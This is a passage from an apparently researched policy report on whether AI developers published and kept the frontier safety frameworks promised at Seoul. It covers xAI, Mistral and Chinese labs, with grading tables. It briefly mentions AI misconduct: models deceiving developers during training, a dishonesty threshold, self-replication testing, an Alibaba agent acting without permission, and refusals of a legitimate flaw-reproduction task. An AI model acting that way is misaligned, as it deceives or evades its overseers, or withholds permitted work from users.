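Outsiders did the public checking instead. METR kept its index of published frameworks, and the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, built the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website that gave each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade. The grades were based on the quality of what companies had written and, where there was evidence, whether they had acted on it. The four companies that joined in February were not graded.

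In a press release on 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group considered the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even in the better frameworks, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the risks that safety experts worry about most, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that deceive people.

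The Midas Project applied a stricter standard than METR, which only lists the frameworks that exist. Ten of the original sixteen signatories are on METR's list, so at least four of the ten companies that the Midas Project said fell short had published a framework, including Meta and xAI. If publishing a document is enough, about two-thirds of the original signatories kept their promise, but by the Midas Project's standard fewer than half did.

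The grades are one organization's opinion, and another could reasonably have graded more leniently or more harshly. But the tracker introduced a visible penalty for missing the deadline, which the governments hadn't done. Jimmy Pham, who managed the programme, said that governments and civil society had to stop companies from enjoying the reputational benefits of safety promises they don't keep.

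The press release includes no replies from the companies. The best evidence that a late company felt obliged to publish a framework is that xAI set itself a new deadline.

### xAI's late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft ready for the summit. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, writes that the company published it in February at the AI Seoul Summit, but the Seoul summit had taken place the previous May, so he must mean Paris. The copy that METR linked in March has 20 February in its file name. xAI may have revised the draft or simply uploaded it again.

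The draft was eight pages long, according to Wiggers's article, quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes it as largely placeholders. The extracts that METR reproduced are tentative, referring to thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to make AI systems safer and to benchmarks that xAI intended to use.

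xAI gave itself until 10 May, exactly three months after the summit opened, to publish a final version, but it missed that date too. The Midas Project noticed, and the technology press reported it within days, including Wiggers on 13 May and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, on 14 May.

xAI released Grok 4 in July. According to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), the company published no account of the model's safety, although Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. xAI deployed the model before finishing its safety framework, which the Seoul commitments were supposed to prevent.

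The final version is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after xAI's own deadline and more than six months after the Paris deadline. xAI (2025) set some numerical limits. For example, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test. When METR updated its comparison in December, it credited xAI with conditions for halting deployment and with accountability arrangements, neither of which it had found in the draft. It no longer credited the company with a timetable for testing.

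AI Lab Watch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework would do very little to reduce risk, and suggested that xAI wasn't thinking seriously about catastrophe. AI Lab Watch added that xAI had not replied.

xAI has since replaced the document twice. On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which it said complied with a new Californian law on AI transparency. xAI (2026) brought another version into effect on 30 June. Despite these updates, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices as a whole.

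xAI's behaviour is mixed evidence about norms. The company never rejected the idea of a safety framework. It published a draft in time for the summit, set a date for the final version and eventually delivered it, which suggests that it felt some obligation. But the obligation was clearly weak. xAI missed two deadlines, for which it received some unfavourable articles and a bad grade, and it still released a major model in the meantime. We also can't tell whether the criticism affected the August version, since xAI might have finished it by then anyway.

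### After the deadline

METR listed twelve publishers in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, though by then several frameworks had newer versions and xAI's was no longer a draft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also counted twelve that December in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In its analysis of the policy that Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, GovAI counted eleven adopters after Anthropic, so the total was still twelve a year after Paris. None of these counts includes a company that first published a framework after March 2025.

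In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, six signatories still have no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. xAI published its framework during the year, and a few of these six should have done the same if they had merely been slow. Apparently nothing else pushed them to finish once the deadline had passed.

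These counts cover only public documents. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework. A developer could write one for the regulator without publishing it, and METR's list would miss it. That would be a sort of adoption, but it would do little to encourage other companies because they couldn't see it.

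The leading companies, at least, kept revising the frameworks they already had. Anthropic issued new versions in March and May 2025, OpenAI in April and Google DeepMind in September. Others seem to have considered the work finished once they had published. In the March 2026 copy of METR's index, Meta's current framework was still the one it had published a week before the Paris summit.

All twelve companies that published frameworks also signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic published before making any such promise, and the other eight published only after signing. In the summer of 2024, Magic became the last company on METR's list to publish a framework without having first promised to.

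## Thin frameworks and what counts as adoption

OpenAI and Cohere are both among the twelve companies on METR's list. OpenAI's framework sets out when the company must halt development of a dangerous model, and in 2026 OpenAI had to determine whether it had reached that point. Cohere's framework has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no conditions for halting development. Counting the two equally measures how many companies have published a framework, which is only one meaning of adoption.

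A company meets what could be called the publication standard once it has published any document on how it manages the risks of its AI. It meets a content standard if the document also contains the core of what signatories promised in Seoul: thresholds for severe risks, a response for when a model reaches one, and a commitment to halt if the response isn't enough. It meets a conduct standard if it follows the document when it has to apply it to a real model. Judging this usually requires information that only the company has.

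### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR's December 2025 comparison largely sorts the documents by content. All twelve describe safeguards of some kind, so they differ in their thresholds and conditions for halting.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
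| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

A "yes" means that METR found the element in the document, whether or not it is any good. On that generous reading, six frameworks have everything the content standard requires. Microsoft makes one of the plainest promises: if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until its methods catch up. G42 must restrict a model's release if its safeguards against misuse fall short, and "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" if its security does.

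Amazon, xAI and Magic set thresholds but commit to halting only development or only deployment, not both. Amazon's threshold for weapons is a model that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). If safeguards can't contain such a model, Amazon promises that "we will not deploy the model" until it has found better safeguards. That promise doesn't stop Amazon from continuing to train the model, whereas the Seoul commitments cover development as well as deployment. According to METR, covering development matters because thieves can steal a model that its developer never released, and because some problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, may only be detectable during training.

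A threshold can also be easy to meet. One of xAI's depends on a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% for deployment.

Magic's policy largely leaves the details to be written later. Once its models score above 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the company must add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities before it develops them much further. That seems reasonable for a company that hasn't reached the frontier. METR doesn't credit Magic with a condition for halting deployment, though the policy does require safeguards before the wide release of any model that triggers its tests. A more lenient reader could put Magic in the group of companies credited with every element.

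The other three frameworks are thin by any reading, because they have no thresholds. Nvidia promises early detection of risks and "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but without a threshold it is free to decide what "necessary" means. Naver commits to testing for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, but its language on halting is much weaker. It says that "in theory" there may be special-purpose systems that "should not be deployed".

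Cohere's framework mostly concerns different dangers: malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Its safeguards include "blocklists, custom classifiers, and prompt injection guard filters", which fit those problems well enough. In a passage quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Cohere says it left out some catastrophic risks, such as AI systems that replicate themselves, because the studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This is a reasoned disagreement with the premise of the Seoul commitments. The original argument had not fully persuaded Cohere, so it probably published a framework to keep its promise or to match its peers.

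### IBM and Samsung

METR lists twelve signatories as having published a framework and six as having none. It places IBM and Samsung in neither group, but mentions them in a note at the end.

IBM has summarized its existing AI governance practices, but METR does not consider the summary a framework for managing severe risks. A description of current practices can be accurate and useful, but it isn't an if-then commitment about dangers that haven't appeared yet. Based on METR's description, IBM's document meets the publication standard for adoption but not the content standard.

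Samsung has published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or an appliance instead of in a data centre. The most capable current models are far too large to run on such devices. The framework may therefore suit Samsung's products but fail to cover frontier models, which were the subject of the pledge Samsung signed.

Nvidia stated that it was not developing frontier models but still published an assessment of frontier risks. This weakens an argument Samsung could make, that a company without frontier models has nothing for a frontier framework to govern. METR counts Nvidia's document and not Samsung's, so it appears to judge documents by their subject, regardless of how capable the company's models are or how strong its promises are.

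That rule is workable, but it includes Cohere and leaves out IBM, even though their documents may constrain the two companies about equally in practice. Cohere's framework excludes several catastrophic risks and does not commit the company to any halt. Counting every document on AI risk would include both IBM and Samsung and bring the total to fourteen. Excluding them for lack of substance would also be a reason to doubt whether Cohere, Naver and Nvidia belong on the list.

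### Scoring the frameworks

Yes-or-no tables can't show how much a company has promised. In a study at SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, how it treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored the fourth, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

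| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Halting (one criterion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
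| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 50% |

The scores apply to the frameworks that were current at the time of the research. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for its May 2025 version. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

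The last column shows a single criterion, halting. For full marks, a company must commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it can't show that its safeguards are good enough. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model it had already released. A framework that never mentions halting gets 0%, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%, one that deals with it partially gets 25%, and one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50%. The higher marks are 75%, 90% and 100%, but no company scored above 50%.

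OpenAI got 50% because it commits to halting further development at its Critical threshold but doesn't discuss withdrawing a released model. Meta's commitment to stop is clear, but it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger another model already poses might not count.

Some of these marks are hard to reconcile with the texts. xAI received 50% for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", while Microsoft received 25% for a firm promise to pause. Perhaps xAI gained credit for addressing the shutdown of a running system, which the checklist asks for. But the researchers also say that they mark down discretionary wording, and "may" leaves the decision to xAI.

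Google DeepMind's 10% is easier to understand, even though METR credits the company with commitments to halt both development and deployment. Its framework gives examples of when a model's risk would be acceptable for further development or deployment, and readers have to infer that the company would otherwise stop. METR counted this implied commitment, while Stelling and colleagues gave it very little credit. Whether Google DeepMind meets the content standard therefore depends on whether an implied commitment is enough.

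The halting criterion accounts for only 3.25% of the overall score, because it makes up 20% of a group of criteria, which makes up 65% of a dimension, which makes up 25% of the total. Anthropic received half marks on it, which contributed about 1.6 of its 34 points. A company could therefore outscore most of its rivals without promising to halt, and an ideal promise would not by itself prevent a low score.

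Stelling and colleagues combined the highest marks that any company had received on each criterion to see what the industry could achieve with its existing ideas. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, triple the median score.

Many of those practices come from companies outside the top group. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Amazon leads on protecting model weights, with nearly three pages of detail that include its encryption standards. Naver scored only 10% overall but got 90% for its testing timetable and another 90% for giving its board the final decision on risk. G42 got 90% for its management risk committee. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, a connection that Stelling and colleagues disclose.)

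Companies that trail the frontier may have better ideas about governance. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they publish, which makes ambitious documents easier to write. A company can easily promise to pause at a dangerous level of capability if it never expects to reach that level.

Frameworks can also become thinner over time. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards to look for weaknesses. The August version dropped that commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in many places. METR found more of its standard elements in the August version than in the draft, but a document can gain sections while its commitments weaken. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, it replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function" and removed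 a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from one of its thresholds. Neither company explained these changes.

### A yardstick from older industries

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. These industries have had decades to develop their methods, while the oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023. An AI company might fairly object that these criteria make any newcomer look negligent.

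Stelling and colleagues accept part of this, calling their criteria aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose the benchmark anyway because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They add that those industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, but that some AI disasters could be too large or too permanent to learn from.

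The 54% figure is a better answer, because every practice in it comes from an AI company's own framework. This answer is strongest for governance, where the combined score is 75% and the median only 20%. Appointing a senior risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, yet most of the twelve have promised neither. The answer is weaker for risk analysis, where even the combined score is 39%. No company has stated the risk it will accept as a severity multiplied by a probability, and possibly nobody yet knows how to do this credibly for AI.

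Even so, a score of 18% does not mean a company has kept 18% of its Seoul promises, because the study also scores measures that signatories never agreed to, such as appointing internal auditors and setting up board risk committees. The study is most useful for comparing frameworks and for showing where even the better ones are vague.

### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers, including some that have never published a framework. Frameworks are one of its six subjects. To assess them, the institute used SaferAI's categories and drew on its evidence, but its own panel of seven experts gave the grades. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

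The panel worked from evidence the institute had gathered by 3 June 2026. Experts graded only the subjects they knew, measured companies against fixed descriptions instead of ranking them, and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged their grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed.

| Company | Published framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Grade for risk assessment |
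|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

xAI (now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*) got a D for its framework. Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, got a D- without having one, as did Alibaba Cloud. That is the smallest gap the grading scale allows.

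The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing general safety commitments. DeepSeek signed the same Chinese commitments and got an F, so signatures alone can't explain the D-. The reviewers found some useful thresholds and threat modelling at xAI, but they saw no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, which in their view left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

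xAI has some grounds for complaint. The institute's evidence sheet lists its framework of August 2025, although xAI had issued a successor that December. The newer document might have earned a better grade, or the same one.

If the panel's view is typical of informed outsiders, a company gains almost nothing in reputation by publishing a thin framework. This should discourage token efforts, but it also gives a holdout little reason to start with a modest document and improve it later.

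### Keeping to the framework

xAI is also the clearest example of a company failing to act on its commitments. It released Grok 4 without a safety report, although its draft framework had promised to share test results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published the month after Grok 4's release, did not include those thresholds.

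Other companies have visibly used their frameworks, as OpenAI did with Astra and Amazon with Nova Premier, though both companies judged themselves.

The index's grades for risk assessment give the most helpful broader view of conduct, because they cover the tests that companies have run on their current flagship models, regardless of what they promised. Only the five companies with frameworks avoided an F. This suggests that frameworks and real testing go together, although the frameworks may not cause the testing. A company that worries about catastrophic risk, or has a large safety staff, is likely to produce both.

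None of the nine companies did well. Meta had increased its testing but left out manipulation, and one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. No company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without the model's help. There was almost no genuinely independent review of companies' test results.

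Some of the evidence on conduct comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute sent to all nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, so the panel judged them on public material alone.

The survey asked about matters that public documents rarely cover, such as whether companies pay their outside testers. The reviewers therefore probably relied at least partly on the companies' own answers when they found that payments limit the independence of testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whistleblowing policies matter here because employees are often the first to know that a company has broken its own rules, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs. Meta and Google DeepMind received credit on whistleblowing for survey answers or related documents, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous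 hotline.

The institute can't verify these answers and assumes they are true, but some are more believable than others. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and a company is unlikely to invent that to improve its grade. An unverified account of good internal procedures deserves more caution.

Regular outside audits would make conduct easier to judge, but few companies have promised them. G42 committed to an annual external audit of its compliance. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had held the required meetings and written the required reports, but would not judge whether its decision to release a model was sound.

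## Developers without a published framework

Six of the twenty signatories still had no framework when METR updated its index in December 2025, ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Several other developers of powerful models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never promised one.

Mistral promised to publish a safety framework and has not done so, which anyone can point out without having a view on AI risk. DeepSeek made no such promise, so a critic has to argue that it should have a framework simply because it builds frontier models. If safety frameworks have become a norm, that argument should carry some weight with DeepSeek.

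### Mistral AI

Mistral, based in Paris, is still trying to compete at the frontier. On 6 October 2026 it opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far, with a trillion parameters. It had trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. It released the weights at the end of the month, so anyone with enough hardware can now download and run the model. The company is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

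Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has no plans to slow down. He warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). The same month, he played down apocalyptic risks and predicted that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months (Journal du Net, 2026, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*).

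His public comments about AI safety are mostly about his rivals. In June, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported his complaint that American companies were engaged in "fear marketing". He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up. In September, the day after OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had failed to meet the company's safety standards, he called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, *A cover for the negligence*, 2026).

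In the September interview, Mensch said that AI agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring for this purpose. But he disputes the idea of catastrophe, and the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them.

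The closest thing to an official defence came in July 2026, after the institute gave Mistral the lowest overall score of the nine companies in its index. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that the index penalizes open models. It said that businesses using an open model can build in whatever controls they need, and that there is also a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral saw independent scrutiny of open models as the check on that power.

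Mistral has a point about scrutiny, since outsiders can test an open model for as long as they like and publish what they find, while their access to a closed model depends on its developer. But they can only start once the weights are out, and nobody can recall weights that others have copied. A safety framework governs the earlier decision about whether to release the weights, which Mistral makes in private.

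Developers that release open models can still write a framework. In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises a report on the risks of each frontier model it releases, whether open or closed.

Even if Mensch is right about his rivals' motives, that is not a reason to publish nothing. If he thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger, Mistral could do almost exactly what Cohere did and publish a framework that names the risks it considers real and explains why it leaves out the rest.

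Large 4 shows what the missing document would have added. Before releasing the weights, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities, so that they could test it in realistic settings. Mistral also reported that the finished model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests on average, the highest rate it had measured for any open model. (Customers can retrain an open model, so the figure describes the model only as Mistral shipped it.)

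This is the kind of testing that signatories promised in Seoul. But Mistral announced on 6 October, while the testing was still under way, that it would release the weights by the end of the month. If Mistral had published a framework with thresholds, the public would have known which results would make it withhold the weights.

Mistral also benefits from other companies' caution. In one cybersecurity test, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Mistral advertises the difference, arguing correctly that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it. But OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests as part of its response to the Critical threshold in its own framework. At least some of the refusals that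 Mistral presents as a weakness therefore happened because OpenAI acted on its framework.

Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice, so it may have privately given a framework to the EU's AI Office. But it did not take part in the G7's voluntary public reporting scheme, to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted reports.

As of early December 2026, Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework, even though EU enforcement has begun. It has continued to sign declarations, however, and in November was one of ten companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) credits the Seoul commitments with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

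### Z.ai and the other signatories

Z.ai, based in Beijing, still had no published framework in June 2026, though it still trains large models. The Future of Life Institute assessed its GLM-5 that spring, and by October Mistral was treating a newer version, GLM-5.3, as one of its main rivals. The two companies' models were nearly tied on one index of coding ability.

Z.ai has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, according to the institute's evidence. They work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The reviewers found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful arrangements for handling incidents. With this many people working on safety, Z.ai could presumably write a framework if it wanted to.

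The reviewers' explanation is that Z.ai leaves the matter to the government. They described deferring entirely to official guidance as "complete passivity" for a company building highly advanced AI. But the institute's report repeats this criticism word for word for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and of the three only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. This criticism is therefore better evidence of how the reviewers see Chinese developers in general than of why Z.ai broke its promise.

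None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, compared with twelve of the seventeen from elsewhere, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). If nationality made no difference, and eight of the twenty companies (the six plus IBM and Samsung) were always going to fail to publish one, the probability that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight is 56 in 1,140, or about 5%. That suggests something about working in China matters, but three companies are very few, and one of them had another reason for losing interest.

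METR lists the remaining four signatories without giving reasons, so any account of their motives is inference.

01.AI, a Chinese company, has a different reason for not publishing a framework. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that it would stop pursuing the very largest models, a month before it signed the Seoul commitments. The American company Inflection AI had similarly turned to selling AI services to businesses after Microsoft hired its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff in March 2024. Inflection signed two months after those hires. Both companies seem to have promised a framework for frontier models after they had given up on building them, so signing associated them with prominent developers while requiring very little of them.

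MiniMax, from Shanghai, has no such excuse. It released a large open model called M2 in October 2025, eight months after promising a framework.

It is less clear why the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, has not published a framework. It still trains Falcon models, but they have become smaller. The largest Falcon model of 2023 had 180 billion parameters, while the largest in the 2025 Falcon-H1 series had 34 billion. The institute may have decided that its models no longer posed the kind of risk that a framework addresses. Being based in the United Arab Emirates doesn't explain the lack of a framework, because G42 is also based there and published one of the more complete ones.

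### Companies that never signed

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, has no published framework but remains a serious developer. The Future of Life Institute kept it in the index because of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence, although it had no top-ten model at the time of selection. DeepSeek then released its V4 model, and Mistral's October comparisons include a version of V4.1.

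DeepSeek seems to test its models for severe risks. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that it has tested them for self-replication, the ability to copy themselves to other computers, and for skill at cyberattacks. Western frameworks cover both dangers, and DeepSeek evidently has people who can test for them. But it has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous the models were or whether DeepSeek changed anything in response.

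In Mistral's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused only 51% of malicious hacking requests, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused 87%. Mistral is a competitor and chose the tests, so the gap warrants some caution, though Mistral had no obvious reason to treat DeepSeek more harshly than Z.ai.

Alibaba, whose cloud division develops the Qwen models, never signed the Seoul commitments and had no published framework in June 2026. It discloses more than DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found it more open than its peers about how often its models act against their developers' intentions. They also thought Alibaba responded properly when one of its AI agents acted without permission. The Qwen team handles the safety of the models, and a company-wide security team handles the rest of the safety work. But Alibaba has not publicly stated which abilities would make it delay or cancel a model.

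Neither company appears to have publicly explained why it has no framework. The closest thing to a statement of their thinking is an article in *Science* with co-authors from both companies. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, the article praises Chinese regulation for being friendly to innovation and openness, and calls for a single AI law to make the rules clearer. This is consistent with the companies expecting the state to set the rules, but employees who co-write an academic article don't necessarily speak for their employer.

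There is less evidence about other Chinese developers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was also in Mistral's comparisons, did not sign the Seoul commitments, and neither did Tencent. None of the three was among the twelve companies that METR listed in December 2025 as having published a framework. METR names companies without a framework only if they signed the Seoul commitments, so the only evidence that these three lack one is their absence from that list, which is a year old.

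The newer Western laboratories Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI have also neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. The first two could not have signed in May 2024, because Safe Superintelligence was announced that June and Thinking Machines launched the following February. New laboratories could adopt the norm from the start by publishing a framework before their first powerful model, much as new countries could adopt women's suffrage at their founding. METR's index contains no example of this from a company founded after the Seoul summit.

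### What Chinese developers have instead

Chinese developers face one set of binding rules, and they can also draw on voluntary commitments, official guidance and a model framework.

| Document | Issued by | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding | Developers register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release |
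| AI Safety Commitments (December 2024, updated July 2025) | Chinese industry bodies | Voluntary | Companies define risk baselines, test their models and fix problems |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | National standards and emergency response bodies | Guidance | Developers and officials prevent loss of control and share information about threats |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Model for companies to adopt | Developers add safeguards at "yellow lines" and restrict models at "red lines" |

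Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the original commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. Five more companies joined when the commitments were updated in July 2025. The new version adds a promise to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse.

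Signatories of the updated version also agree to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". These sound much like the thresholds in a safety framework, but Seoul signatories must publish and justify their thresholds, and halt if they can't keep a model below them. Under the Chinese commitments, a company could set a baseline without disclosing it. In the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote, companies promise to remedy problems but not to halt. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments as "generic".

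The Governance Framework 2.0 is national guidance that developers are not legally required to follow, but its language about catastrophe is stronger than that of many companies. It calls for strictly preventing losses of control "that could threaten the survival and development of humanity". It also covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and recognizes that people can misuse open-source models. Officials would grade risks by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. The guidance proposes a national database of AI vulnerabilities so that companies can learn about each other's problems.

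The closest Chinese counterpart to a company framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Their document sets yellow lines as early warnings. A developer whose model approaches one adds protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. The document covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and proposes specific tests. For biology, these include two existing benchmarks that measure a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and its skill at laboratory research tasks. It also recommends that developers forecast a model's abilities before training.

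This template has the structure of a safety framework, and is arguably a better one than Cohere's or Naver's, but no developer has committed to it. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for frontier risks with methods similar to those used in the United States and Britain, but none of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had turned the template into a published framework of its own by June 2026.

If a Chinese company trained a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, then under the Shanghai template it would test for this ability before release, find that the model had crossed the red line on "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and restrict it. Under the voluntary commitments, the company would assess the model against its own private baseline and choose a remedy it thought suitable. Under the Governance Framework, it would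 know only that officials consider such a model dangerous.

Only the Interim Measures could force the company to act. Before offering the model to the public, the company would have to satisfy regulators that it upheld "core socialist values", avoided discrimination, respected individual rights and was reasonably transparent and reliable. A 2025 technical standard lists 31 categories of risk to check, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A regulator who learned about the pathogen problem would surely object, but the assessment isn't mainly designed to find it.

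### Another route or deference to the state

A defender of the Chinese companies could argue that they are working toward the same goal in a different way. In the United States and Europe, voluntary frameworks appeared first and laws followed. China already had a regulator that must approve public-facing models, so a company's own promises would add less. Chinese leaders have also shown that they take AI risks seriously. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the dangers to monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

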